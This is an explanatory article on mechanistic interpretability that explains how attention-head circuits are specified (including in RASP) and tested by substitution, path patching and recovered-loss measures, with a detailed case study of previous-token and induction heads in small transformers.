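# Specifying attention-head circuits and testing them by substitution

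## Attention heads, circuits and what a specification states

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at every position, computes a probability for each possible next token. Training sets millions or billions of numerical weights without labelling what any of them do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out afterwards what the weights do. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

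Attention heads are the components of a network that carry information from one position in the text to another. A researcher may claim, for instance, that one head fetches the word before the current one, that a later head uses the result to look up an earlier passage, and that together they explain why a model repeats a name correctly. A set of connected parts claimed to carry out a given behaviour is called a circuit. To test such a claim, the researcher must write it down precisely enough for an experiment to contradict it. This written version is called a specification. In a substitution test, the researcher replaces part of the network with something that is equivalent if the specification is right, then measures how much the behaviour changes.

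### The attention equation

At each position the network keeps a running vector called the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token there, and every component reads from it and adds its output to it. The stream does no processing itself, and whatever a component adds stays until another component cancels it. Elhage and colleagues say the stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. A single head works in a much smaller space, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can easily write to parts of the stream that do not overlap.

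Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. A head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

The query encodes what position $i$ looks for, the key what it offers for matching, and the value what it hands over once matched. The head then scores every pair of positions and turns the scores into weights. With the scaling factor that Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, include, the weights are

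$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad j \le i$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax exponentiates the scores in a row and divides by their total, so the weights are positive and sum to one. The condition $j \le i$ holds for models that predict the next token, where a position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions. The matrix $A$ is the attention pattern. Finally, the head averages the values with these weights and multiplies by an output matrix:

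$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

The vector $h_i$ goes into the residual stream at position $i$. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and their outputs add up, so it makes sense to study one head at a time. Most transformers also have MLP layers between the attention layers, which transform each position separately.

### Where a head attends and what it writes

Substituting the definitions back in shows that the four matrices act only in pairs. The score for positions $i$ and $j$ is, up to scaling, $x_i^{T} W_{QK}\, x_j$ with $W_{QK} = W_Q^{T} W_K$, and the output is $\sum_j A_{ij} W_{OV}\, x_j$ with $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. The QK circuit determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit determines what it writes when it attends there.

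Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to show why the split matters. Suppose we run the model once and save every attention pattern, then run it again with those patterns forced into place. In an attention-only model, ignoring normalisation, the output of the second run is a linear function of the input tokens, because the patterns were the only nonlinear part.

The split also predicts a particular kind of error. For example, a head might help complete both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". Its QK circuit makes the positions of "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV circuit then raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay". The OV circuit has no information about which word is attending to "keep", so the head also raises the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors when they read the weights of one-layer models.

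### Three ways for one head to feed another

A head in the first layer can read only tokens and positions. From the second layer on, the residual stream also contains the outputs of earlier heads, which a later head can read through its query, key or value input.

In Q-composition, an earlier head's output enters the later head's query and changes which keys that query matches. In K-composition, it enters the key and changes which queries that key matches. Both alter the attention pattern. In V-composition, it enters the value, so the pattern stays the same but the later head moves information that the earlier head had already moved. Two heads linked in this way behave like one "virtual" head, with attention pattern $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$ and output matrix $W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}$. For example, two previous-token heads in succession move information from the token two places back. Elhage and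 colleagues suggest this may be why heads that attend exactly two places back seem to be rare.

The weights alone give a first hint of which heads are connected. For K-composition, Elhage and colleagues compute

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} \rVert_F \; \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}$$

where the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and they subtract the value expected of random matrices. The score for queries uses the transpose of $W_{QK}^{h_2}$, and the score for values uses $W_{OV}^{h_2}$. In their two-layer model the only sizeable scores were for K-composition, between one first-layer head and several second-layer heads. That is the arrangement behind induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence. (They later posted a correction, because a software bug had distorted the diagram of these scores.)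 In any case a large score means only that the later head is able to read what the earlier one writes. Whether it matters on real text takes an intervention to settle.

### Writing a head as a small program

Matrices are a poor format for stating a claim like "this head fetches the previous token". *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language that suits such claims better. Its operations mirror the parts of a transformer, and two of them together describe an attention head.

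The operation `select(keys, queries, predicate)` compares every key with every query and returns a table of true and false entries, with one row per query. This table represents the attention pattern. The operation `aggregate(selector, values)` then averages, for each row, the values in the columns marked true. If a row has no true entries, the result is a default, usually 0. *Tracr* (2023), which presents a compiler from RASP to transformer weights, gives an example in which the keys are the positions 0, 1, 2, the queries are 1, 0, 2 and the predicate is "less than". The query 1 selects only position 0, the query 0 selects nothing, and the query 2 selects positions 0 and 1. Aggregating the values 10, 20, 30 therefore gives 10, 0, 15.

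A previous-token head takes one line:

`prev = aggregate(select(indices, indices - 1, ==), tokens)`

Each position offers its own index as a key and looks for the index one lower. On the sequence A B C A this produces:

| Position | Token | Index sought | Position selected | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | −1 | none | default (blank) |
| 1 | B | 0 | 0 | A |
| 2 | C | 1 | 1 | B |
| 3 | A | 2 | 2 | C |

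The two A's get different outputs because the head's output depends on the previous token, not on the token itself. The head adds this output to the residual stream without overwriting what is already there, so position 1 now holds two facts, "this token is B" and "the previous token is A", and a later head can use either.

At position 0 the notation lets a head select nothing, but a real head cannot, because its softmax weights must sum to one. It can attend only to that position, so it writes some function of the first A into the stream. Elhage and colleagues observed something similar in induction heads, which attend to a special start token when they find no match; the value vector at such a position tends to be small, so the head writes little. A careful specification has to cover this case. It also has to account for attention that is spread across tokens. RASP weights are all-or-nothing,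 but the previous-token head in Elhage and colleagues' two-layer model put most of its weight on the previous token and some on the current token and the one two back.

A RASP program proves that a transformer could solve a task in a certain way, not that a trained one does, and high accuracy on the task is little evidence that it does. Weiss and colleagues tested this by training transformers of exactly the size their programs required on eight tasks. Accuracy was nearly always above 99.5%, but they recorded a full match between the learned attention patterns and the program's for only one task, counting how often each token occurs in a sequence with a start marker. The sorting program fared worst. It required two layers, but networks with one layer still averaged 99.0%, apparently by counting every token with near-uniform attention and using the counts to produce the sorted order.

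### A list of heads is not a specification

Many circuit papers end with a list of the attention heads that matter. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, call this localisation, which they say finds the parts of a network that matter for a behaviour without considering what those parts compute. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, aim to test stronger hypotheses about what information is present at each part of a model and how the model combines it. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, describe the aim more generally as finding an intelligible algorithm that faithfully simplifies the network.

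A list of heads gives only the previous-token head's number, while the specification has an entry for each of the head's inputs and one for its output. The query and key inputs carry positions, and the value input carries the token's identity. The output is an intermediate variable, "the previous token", which a named later head reads through its key. Each entry can be wrong on its own, and each leads to a prediction that we can't get from the list. For example, in the sequence A B C A, counting positions from 0, replacing the first A with D should change the head's output at position 1 from A to D. Replacing B with D should change the output at position 2 but not at position 1. From the list, we can predict only that removing the head will do some harm.

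A specification should also give positions, which automatic searches for circuits have often ignored. Haklay and colleagues measured the effect of ignoring them on a sentence-completion task in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 heads. They ranked connections by importance twice. One ranking added up the absolute scores at every position, and the other let positive and negative scores at different positions cancel first. The top 1% of connections in the two rankings differed in 17.1% of their members, compared with 3.9% between rankings made by one method on different subsets of the data. A connection can help at one position and hurt at another, and a single score for all positions hides both effects.

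### What to swap

The coarsest swap replaces a component's whole output. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses the network's computation graph to distinguish this from a finer operation. In this graph, nodes are components and edges run from each component to those that read its output. Patching a node changes its output for every component that reads it, while patching an edge changes it for only one. Only edge patching can support a claim such as "head 2 uses head 1's output".

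Treating an attention head as one reader is too coarse, because a head reads the stream three times. Haklay and colleagues therefore give each head separate query, key and value edges, and describe what patching each one does. A new value vector at position $j$ changes what moves from $j$ but leaves the attention pattern as it was. A new key at $j$ changes one score in a query's row, and the softmax then shifts all the other weights in that row a little. A new query at $i$ changes the entire row for $i$. Testing a claim that the keys carry some variable therefore requires a key patch, because if the researcher swaps the whole head, a mistake about the values can look like a mistake about the keys.

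One can also replace only the attention pattern, keeping the head's real values and output matrix. This tests a claim about where the head attends, but not what it writes. Replacing the entire head with a module built to the specification tests the specified inputs, matching rule and output together.

### What to put in its place

The choice of replacement matters as much as the choice of part:

| Replacement | What the network loses | Claim under test |
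|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything in the activation, including its constant part | The network needs this component for the behaviour |
| Average over a dataset | Whatever varies across the dataset | The behaviour depends on the part that varies |
| Value from a random other input (resampling) | The same, but the new value is one the network really produces | The activation carries nothing the behaviour needs |
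| Value from a chosen second input (interchange intervention) | The original values of the variables on which the two inputs differ | The activation carries the named variable, and the output should change as the specification predicts |
| Idealised component | Everything the specification leaves out | The named variables and the stated rule are enough |

Replacing an activation with zero is the simplest substitution to implement and the hardest to defend. Zero has no special meaning in the network, so later components may receive inputs unlike any in training, and some of the damage can come from that unfamiliarity. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) recommends mean or resampled activations for that reason, and because they delete only what varies across the chosen dataset and keep what is constant, such as general grammar. The result therefore depends on the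 dataset. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), two prompts differ only in naming Angela Merkel or Joe Biden. Swapping activations between them will find components that handle that difference but miss those that register "the answer is a country", which behave the same on both prompts.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) distinguishes mean ablation, which inserts the average activation, from resampling, which averages the effects of many different insertions. Suppose an activation equals +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the rest. Mean ablation inserts 0, a value the network never produces, while resampling inserts only +1 or −1.

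Whether an attention head appears to matter can depend on which replacement the experimenter uses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 small prompts of the form "The organization estimates that 40-", with the number varying from 0 to 100. The model continues with another number 88.1% of the time. When they added random noise to the number and let the corrupted signal through head 5.6 (layer 5, head 6, both counted from zero), the figure fell to 82.5%. When they sent through what the head computes for a different number, it stayed at 88.0%. For head 6.1, the figures were 83.9% with noise and 88.3% with a different number. The likely reading, which the paper offers as speculation, is that these heads help the model recognise that a number is present. It took both replacements to show that the heads matter for detecting a number but not for identifying which one.

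The direction of the substitution also affects what a test shows. Putting activations from a corrupted input into a clean run ("noising") shows which components must stay intact. Putting clean activations into a corrupted run ("denoising") shows which components are enough to restore the behaviour. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, labels these as tests of necessity and sufficiency, and treats zero ablation as a fallback for when no contrasting pair of inputs exists. The labels hold only relative to the pair of inputs and the state of the rest of the network. If two heads do the same job, noising either one alone may have no effect even though the job is essential.

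The most direct way to test the content of a specification is to replace the model's activations with idealised ones built only from the variables in the specification. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did this for a task in which the right answer depends on two names and their order. They rebuilt internal activations from these three variables and ran the model on the reconstructions. If the model still performs well, the variables are sufficient. To test necessity, they replaced the activations with their mean over the dataset plus whatever the reconstruction had missed. If the three variables carry everything relevant, this should hurt performance as much as inserting the mean alone.

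None of these choices has become standard. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) still lists the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution as settings that change results and that papers often leave implicit. It also repeats an older warning that a swap can appear to succeed when patching part of an activation produces the predicted change by switching on a pathway that the network does not normally use.

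### Path patching

Path patching applies the edge idea to whole paths through the network. Wang and colleagues introduced it in 2022 to measure how one head affects the query, key or value input of another, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended it to any set of paths from input to output.

Their running example is a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to its input:

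$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input appears four times, once for each path to the output. Path patching gives every appearance its own copy:

$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

Paths that are important under the hypothesis receive the reference input $x_r$, and all the others receive a counterfactual input $x_c$. For example, let $f_0(x) = 2x$ and $f_1(y) = y^2$, with a reference input of 1 and a counterfactual of 3. The unpatched output is 12. Sending the counterfactual down the single path through $f_0$ into $f_1$ (the copy $x_3$) gives 52. Patching the whole output of $f_0$ gives 56, because it also changes what $f_0$ sends straight to the output. The extra 4 comes from that direct path, so patching the node overstates the effect of the link between the two layers.

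*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) describes the procedure in a transformer as three runs: one on the original input, one on the altered input, and a final one that combines saved activations from both to isolate the chosen path. To test whether a previous-token head feeds a later head's key, the experimenter computes that key from a residual stream in which only the previous-token head's contribution comes from the altered run. The later head's query and value, and every other component that reads the previous-token head's output, keep their original inputs.

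Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues usually swap everything that is unimportant under the hypothesis and predict no change. An interchange intervention instead swaps something important and predicts a particular change, so the experimenter needs a named variable. Path patching on its own has no such variable, so it can confirm that a later head's key depends on the previous-token head, but not that the information passed between them is "the previous token was A". Causal scrubbing fills this gap by specifying which inputs should count as equivalent at each point.

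### Recovered loss

Exact agreement between the patched and the original network almost never happens, so the tests need a scale. The usual measure of behaviour is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next; lower is better. Let $L_{\text{full}}$ be the average loss of the intact network, $L_{\text{base}}$ the loss when the baseline ablation has destroyed everything in question, and $L_{\text{test}}$ the loss when the parts that the hypothesis calls important are back in place. Then

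$$\text{recovered loss} = \frac{L_{\text{base}} - L_{\text{test}}}{L_{\text{base}} - L_{\text{full}}}$$

With losses of 3.0 for the full network, 4.0 for the baseline and 3.25 for the test, the hypothesis recovers 75%. A negative score means that the hypothesis did worse than ablating everything.

Averages can flatter. Suppose the network has a loss of 2 on each of two tokens, the patched network has 1 and 3, and the baseline has 4 and 4. The patched average equals the original, so recovered loss is 100%, although the patched network is wrong about both tokens. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore prefer to measure the discrepancy on each example before averaging. They call the result the average unexplained effect (AUE), divide it by the same quantity for the hypothesis that no path matters (the average total effect, ATE), and report

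$$\text{proportion explained} = \left(1 - \frac{\text{AUE}}{\text{ATE}}\right) \times 100\%$$

On the two tokens this gives 50%. But sometimes the experimenter wants cancellation. When prompts ask which of two animals is bigger, part of the model's preference comes from how common each animal's name is. Pairing each prompt with one that asks which is smaller averages that part out.

The percentage of recovered loss also depends on the baseline in its denominator. If the network is nearly always right and confident, feeding it a different input produces a very large baseline loss, so even a poor hypothesis scores close to 100%. In such cases, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest comparing against a uniform guess or the frequencies of the possible answers. Other papers don't use a baseline. The "soft faithfulness" that Haklay and colleagues report is the circuit's score on the task divided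 by the full model's, so 90% soft faithfulness is not equivalent to 90% recovered loss.

A specification can also score high while omitting parts of the circuit. If five identical heads decide an output by majority vote, any three of them reproduce it perfectly, so a specification that leaves out the other two still gets a perfect score. Even a list of heads can score high without specifying what the heads do. In the GPT-2 small experiments, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues recovered 72.8% of the loss by keeping only heads 9.1 and 8.8, and 98.0% by keeping eight of the 144 heads. They had picked those heads by size of effect, without a hypothesis about what any of them reads or writes.

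## The induction head, with its query, key and value inputs tested separately

An induction head continues a repeated sequence. Suppose a text contains "Mr. Dursley" and later "Mrs. Durs", and the tokeniser splits the surname into "D", "urs" and "ley". At the second "urs", an induction head attends to the first "ley" and raises the probability that "ley" comes next.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head only by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise the probability of the token it attends to (copying). They use random tokens because in ordinary text a head could pass the test by attending to any earlier word that plausibly comes next. The definition does not cover how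 the head finds the right position, so a specification has to add that.

### The two-head specification

One head can't do this alone. The right position to attend to is the one whose *previous* token matches the current token, but a first-layer head scores a pair of positions using only the tokens at those two positions. So an earlier head must first bring the previous token along. The standard specification therefore has two heads in different layers:

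| | Previous-token head (layer 0) | Induction head (layer 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The position one place back | The current token |
| Key | Each position's own index | The previous token, as written by the layer-0 head |
| Value | The token | The token |
| Output | "The previous token is ..." | Higher probability for the token it attends to |

In RASP, the induction head takes one more line, which uses `prev`, the output of the previous-token head:

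`induct = aggregate(select(prev, tokens, ==), tokens)`

With both heads restricted to the current and earlier positions, the sequence A B C A gives:

| Position | Token (query and value) | Previous token (key) | Position selected | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | blank | none | blank |
| 1 | B | A | none | blank |
| 2 | C | B | none | blank |
| 3 | A | C | 1 | B |

At position 3 the query is A, and only position 1 has A as its key, so the head copies B. Without the restriction to earlier positions, the query B at position 1 would match the key at position 2, and the head would copy a token the model has not reached yet. If A had occurred twice before with different successors, the head would attend to both successors and raise the probability of each.

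The same claim has a form in the weights. Write $t_i$ for the embedding of the token at position $i$, and ignore normalisation and all other heads. After layer 0, the residual stream at position $j$ holds $t_j + W_{OV}^{0}\, t_{j-1}$. The induction head's score for attending from $i$ to $j$ is then

$$t_i^{T} W_{QK}^{1}\, t_j \;+\; t_i^{T} W_{QK}^{1} W_{OV}^{0}\, t_{j-1}$$

Under the specification, only the second term matters, and it is large when $t_i$ and $t_{j-1}$ are the same token. Elhage and colleagues checked this by computing the eigenvalues of the combined matrix, because a matrix that matches tokens with themselves tends to have positive eigenvalues. For every induction head in their two-layer model, both this matrix and the copying matrix had strongly positive eigenvalues.

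That supports the matching rule but doesn't exclude other contributions to the score. The score still includes the first term, and it also depends on the outputs of the other layer-0 heads, which the formula left out. Models that keep position information in the residual stream can also use a different algorithm, in which one head finds the earlier copy of the current token and fetches its position so that a later head can attend to the next position. Either algorithm could produce the expected attention pattern.

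### Replacing attention patterns with ideal ones

Adam Scherlis of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research reported an early substitution test in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. He and his colleagues reliably found induction heads in two-layer attention-only transformers. They replaced one head's attention scores with an idealised version, kept its real values and output matrix, and compared the resulting change in loss with the change from ablating the head.

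Exact previous-token attention in the layer-0 head recovered 99% of the loss difference. A simple rule for the induction head, attending to the first token and to exact matches of the form [A][B]...[A], recovered only about 65%. The model's induction heads also matched on two tokens in a row, as in [A][B][C]...[A][B], and adding these matches to the rule recovered another 10%. About a quarter of the induction head's contribution therefore depended on attention that neither rule describes.

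These percentages concern where each head attends. They reveal little about what produces that attention, because the experimenter writes the scores in directly and the query and key never enter the substituted model. A head could attend perfectly to [B] for reasons unrelated to the previous-token head, although Scherlis also reported that composition with the previous-token head dominated the induction head's QK circuit. Testing the key and query entries requires a different experiment.

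### One input at a time

A Redwood team ran that experiment later in 2022. Their model had two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP layers. It added position information to queries and keys but never to the residual stream. This seems to rule out the rival algorithm, since no head could fetch a position. The team picked head 0.0 as the previous-token head and heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads by looking at attention patterns.

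They measured the loss only after tokens where induction tends to help. They chose these tokens by comparing two simple predictors on web text. One used only how often each token follows another in general, and the other adjusted those odds by what had followed the token earlier in the same text. They included a token if the adjustment lowered the average loss by more than a small threshold. The test still includes cases where induction misleads, because they did not select texts by whether induction gave the right answer.

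For the baseline, they ran the two induction heads on an unrelated text while the rest of the network processed the real one. The loss rose from 0.160 to 0.213. Each score below is the share of this 0.053 gap that the model recovered when chosen inputs to the induction heads came from the real text again:

- **Value.** The real text supplied the token embeddings, and the unrelated text supplied everything that layer 0 had written. This recovered 90%.
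- **Query.** The same split, applied to the query, recovered only 51%.
- **Key.** The real text supplied only the previous-token head's output. The embedding and the other seven layer-0 heads came from the unrelated text. This recovered 79%.

To test the key input, the team took head 0.0's attention pattern from the unrelated text and let the head read the real text only at the position one place back. Leaving the head intact would have shown that the induction heads rely on it, but not that it works as a previous-token head.

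This explains why 79% is compatible with Scherlis's 99%. His substitution left the other layer-0 heads and the embedding in place, so it tested only whether the previous-token head attends to the previous token. The Redwood test also removed every other contribution to the key. A smaller difference is that Scherlis used an ideal pattern, which always points one place back, while the Redwood test borrowed a pattern from another text, which sometimes points elsewhere when it shouldn't.

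### Why the joint score is lower

With all three restrictions applied together, the model recovered 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. The specification had passed its separate tests with scores between 51% and 90%, but as a whole it missed about two thirds of what the induction heads contribute.

Each separate test is lenient because the other two inputs keep all the information they have in the real network. With a damaged query, the head can still use intact keys and copy intact values. In the joint test, no input is left intact to compensate. The head helps the model only if its query and key match in the right place *and* its value carries the right token, so losses at one input compound losses at another.

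The numbers fit this picture closely. If each restriction kept its own share of the benefit independently of the others, the shares would multiply: 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is 0.36, against a measured 0.35. The same multiplication comes within about a point of the joint result for every later version of the hypothesis:

| Real information that reaches the induction heads | Query | Key | Value | Product | Tested together |
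|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial specification | 51% | 79% | 90% | 36% | 35% |
| Plus all layer-0 heads, through their typical attention to the current or previous token | 76% | 86% | 97% | 63% | 62% |
| Plus the last three tokens for query and key | 87% | 91% | 97% | 77% | 76% |
| Plus four layer-0 heads left intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 92% | 91% |
| Three of those heads idealised instead, for the query | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% | 86% |
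| Plus typical and atypical previous-token attention | 97% | 94% | 97% | 88% | 89% |

Reporting only separate tests can make a specification look much better than it is. For example, three scores of 80% would multiply to a combined score of 51%.

The low joint score didn't surprise some of Olsson's co-authors, who guessed the result roughly correctly when the team described the experiment and asked them to predict it. They had apparently never considered the simple two-head explanation a complete account of a trained model.

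### What the first refinements added

The initial specification assumes that the query and value come straight from the token embedding. But many layer-0 heads put substantial attention on the current position. The output of such a head is the current token's embedding multiplied by a fixed matrix, so the residual stream holds the same token in several forms. An induction head trained on this stream will learn to read all of them. Removing the extra forms therefore removes part of the signal, even though the embedding still identifies the token.

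The team let the real text pass through every layer-0 head, using only the current position for queries and values, and both the current and previous positions for keys. They still took the layer-0 attention patterns from the unrelated text, so the test would show whether the induction heads needed a layer-0 head to attend differently depending on context. The joint score rose from 35% to 62%, with the largest gain in the query.

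The team next let the query and the key each read the current token and the two before it, because induction heads might respond more strongly when two tokens match in a row, as Scherlis had found. In the Dursley example, both "D" and "urs" match. Such a match needs the extra token in both the query and the key. The joint score rose to 76%, and three tokens was the smallest window that captured nearly all of the effect.

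Part of what remained was an artefact of the test. Heads 0.2 and 0.5, and to some extent 0.1, attend to every earlier copy of the current token. At "Democratic", for example, head 0.2 spreads its attention over all the places where that token has appeared. In layer 0 this doesn't change the output, because every copy has the same embedding. But it ruins the substitution, because a pattern borrowed from another text puts weight on positions that matched there and don't match here. A head that always reads the current token then seems to read it only part of the time.

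The team's quickest remedy was to leave these three heads and the previous-token head intact when computing queries and keys. This brought the joint score to 91% but weakened the claim, because anything those four heads compute, from any part of the text, could now affect the queries and keys.

### The residual rewrite

A better remedy was to state what the three self-attending heads contribute and let only that through. The team used an identity that holds for any two quantities:

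$$a = b + (a - b)$$

Here $a$ is the head's real output, and $b$ is what it would output if it attended only to its own position. The difference $a - b$ is the error of this idealisation. Replacing $a$ with $b + (a - b)$ leaves the network unchanged as long as both terms come from the same text. The test is to take $b$ from the real text and $a - b$ from the unrelated one. If the idealisation captures everything relevant, this swap should not worsen the network's performance.

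With single numbers in place of vectors, suppose the head outputs 5 on the real text and the idealised version outputs 4, so the error is 1. On the unrelated text, the outputs are 9 and 7, so the error is 2. The substituted output is 4 + 2 = 6. If the hypothesis is right, the induction head should work as well with 6 as with 5.

If the real head nearly always has an error of a certain size, later components will have adapted to it, so inserting 4 without any error may give them an input unlike any they received in training. Borrowing a real error keeps its typical size. The substitution still isn't perfectly natural, since the error no longer fits the text that produced $b$, and the network might never produce the sum of the two.

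The device works for more than attention patterns. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that $b$ can be the projection of an activation onto a chosen subspace, and the test then shows whether the rest of the activation matters. If $b$ is the average activation, the test becomes a version of mean ablation.

The team applied the rewrite to the three self-attending heads in the query and returned to the three-token window for the keys. The joint score was 86%, five points below the version with intact heads. They still preferred this hypothesis because it is more specific about the mechanism and so permits more extreme interventions. The preference makes sense, because a hypothesis can score high by specifying little. For example, the hypothesis that everything in the network matters recovers 100% by definition. With the rewrite, the team could explain that heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 matter to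 the query because they deliver additional copies of the current token, whereas the 91% version identifies the heads but not what they pass on.

The drop from 91% to 86% came from the keys, where the test again took the previous-token head's pattern from another text. That head doesn't always attend to the previous token. In "I've", where the tokeniser splits the apostrophe into two tokens, "ve" attends to "I" instead. The head also behaves unusually after "a" or "an", after certain quotation marks, and at a full stop or the word "to". The team wrote a rule that uses these cases to label each position typical or atypical, and borrowed attention only from positions with the same label. This raised the joint score to 89%. They called the rule clearly somewhat wrong, since a full stop and a preceding "a" shift the attention in different directions but the rule gives them the same label.

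### A head with a second job

In 2023, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues repeated the investigation with path patching on a model of the same design, in which the three heads had the same numbers. They measured the loss on every token of the held-out texts, whether or not induction tends to help there, and they used the proportion explained, which doesn't let errors on different tokens cancel. Both choices lower the scores. But their initial hypothesis about the key input was more lenient, because it let the previous-token head read any earlier token.

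| Hypothesis | Value | Query | Key | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct embedding for value and query, previous-token head for key | 64.1% | 48.7% | about 53% | 28.2% |
| Plus all layer-0 heads at the relevant positions | 86.2% | 72.6% | 55.8% | 48.6% |

The query and value improved as they had for the Redwood team. The key hardly moved, which suggested that it uses tokens from further back. Letting the query and key read three tokens each brought the joint score to 55.2%. (On this scale the scores don't multiply: the initial three would give 17%, well below the measured 28.2%. The close fit in the earlier experiments may depend on their averaged loss.)

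To find out what was still missing, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues looked at which tokens the patched model predicted worse than the original. Many were names that had already appeared in the text, such as "Newport", in places where no repeated sequence led up to them. They proposed that head 1.5 also does something simpler, which they call parroting. It raises the predicted probability of any token that has appeared earlier, more so for tokens that often repeat in the training data. This behavior corresponds to the first term in the score formula above, $t_i^{T} W_{QK}^{1}\, t_j$, which gives some tokens a high score regardless of what came before them. The specification leaves this term out.

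On the subset of the data where induction helps, the hypothesis left an average error of 0.219 against a baseline of 0.907, so it explained about 76%. On the subset of tokens that merely repeat something from earlier in the text, the error was 0.777 against a baseline of 1.444, so it explained about 46%. Adding paths that let the key of head 1.5 read the attended token itself raised the joint score on the full data to 73.5%.

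A low score can therefore mean that the specification of induction is wrong, or that the head also does other things. How much those other things affect the score depends on the choice of data, and the Redwood team's list of tokens had left out much of the parroting.

In one example, the patched model did better than the original. After "Newport Folk ... Newport", the original model predicts "Folk" again, as an induction head should, but the text continues with "Jazz". The patched model is worse at induction, so it has a lower loss on "Jazz". In an average over tokens, this failure to reproduce the original model's behaviour would count in the hypothesis's favour.

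### Perfect attention patterns during training

The tests so far intervene on a trained network, but Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, fixed parts of the circuit during training. In this method, which they call clamping, the experimenters set the values of chosen activations at every training step, and the remaining weights adapt to them.

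The models are two-layer attention-only transformers trained on a small task. Each sequence shows two images with labels, then a third image of the same class as one of the two, and the model has to give the third image's label. The labels change at random from sequence to sequence, so the model can't memorise them. The induction circuit fits this task exactly, because the query is the last image, the key at each label position is the image before it, and the value is the label.

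In normal training the loss stays on a plateau, where the model guesses between the two labels, and then drops suddenly. Learning to attend to the previous token does not seem to be the main cause of the plateau, although a common explanation was that the previous-token head and the induction head are useless without each other, so neither improves until both begin to work. When Singh and colleagues clamped one first-layer head to a perfect previous-token pattern from the start, the loss curve kept much the same shape. Clamping the first layer's copying as well shortened the drop from about 200,000 training steps to about 75,000.

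The loss fell smoothly from the beginning only when they clamped the whole matching operation and left the network to learn just the copying. From a series of such runs, they concluded that three parts develop together: the first layer's previous-token operation, the match between query and key, and the copying of the value. Training data affect these parts separately. The network learned the matching more slowly when there were more image classes, and the copying more slowly when there were more possible labels.

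This experiment and the one behind Scherlis's 99% both use a perfect previous-token pattern, but they provide different kinds of evidence. Scherlis tested whether a trained head's deviations from the pattern matter to the network that learned with them. Training a network with the pattern already in place can't test this, because the network never adapts to such deviations. It does show that the division into query, key and value inputs corresponds to parts that a network can learn at different speeds.

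The fully trained networks were also more complicated than the two-head specification. Removing the strongest induction head left accuracy at about 98%, and so did keeping that head and removing every other second-layer head. Three previous-token heads fed several induction heads in overlapping combinations. Unlike in the standard account, the induction heads' values came partly from other first-layer heads. This redundancy affects any score that divides by the effect of ablating a single head, because when other heads can take over, the ablation does little damage and leaves little loss to recover.

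### The same inputs in other architectures

Evidence from models with a billion or more parameters is thinner. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports a removal test on three of them. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) describes ablating eight or nine previous-token heads per model and measuring how often the model correctly continued a repeated synthetic sequence:

| Model | Intact | Previous-token heads ablated | Random heads ablated |
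|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

The direction of the effect fits the specification, but accuracy was so low to begin with that it could not fall far. Ablating random heads caused most of the same drop in OLMoE and more than doubled accuracy in OLMo. In any case, the test shows only that induction needs these heads, not whether their output matters through the key or through other routes.

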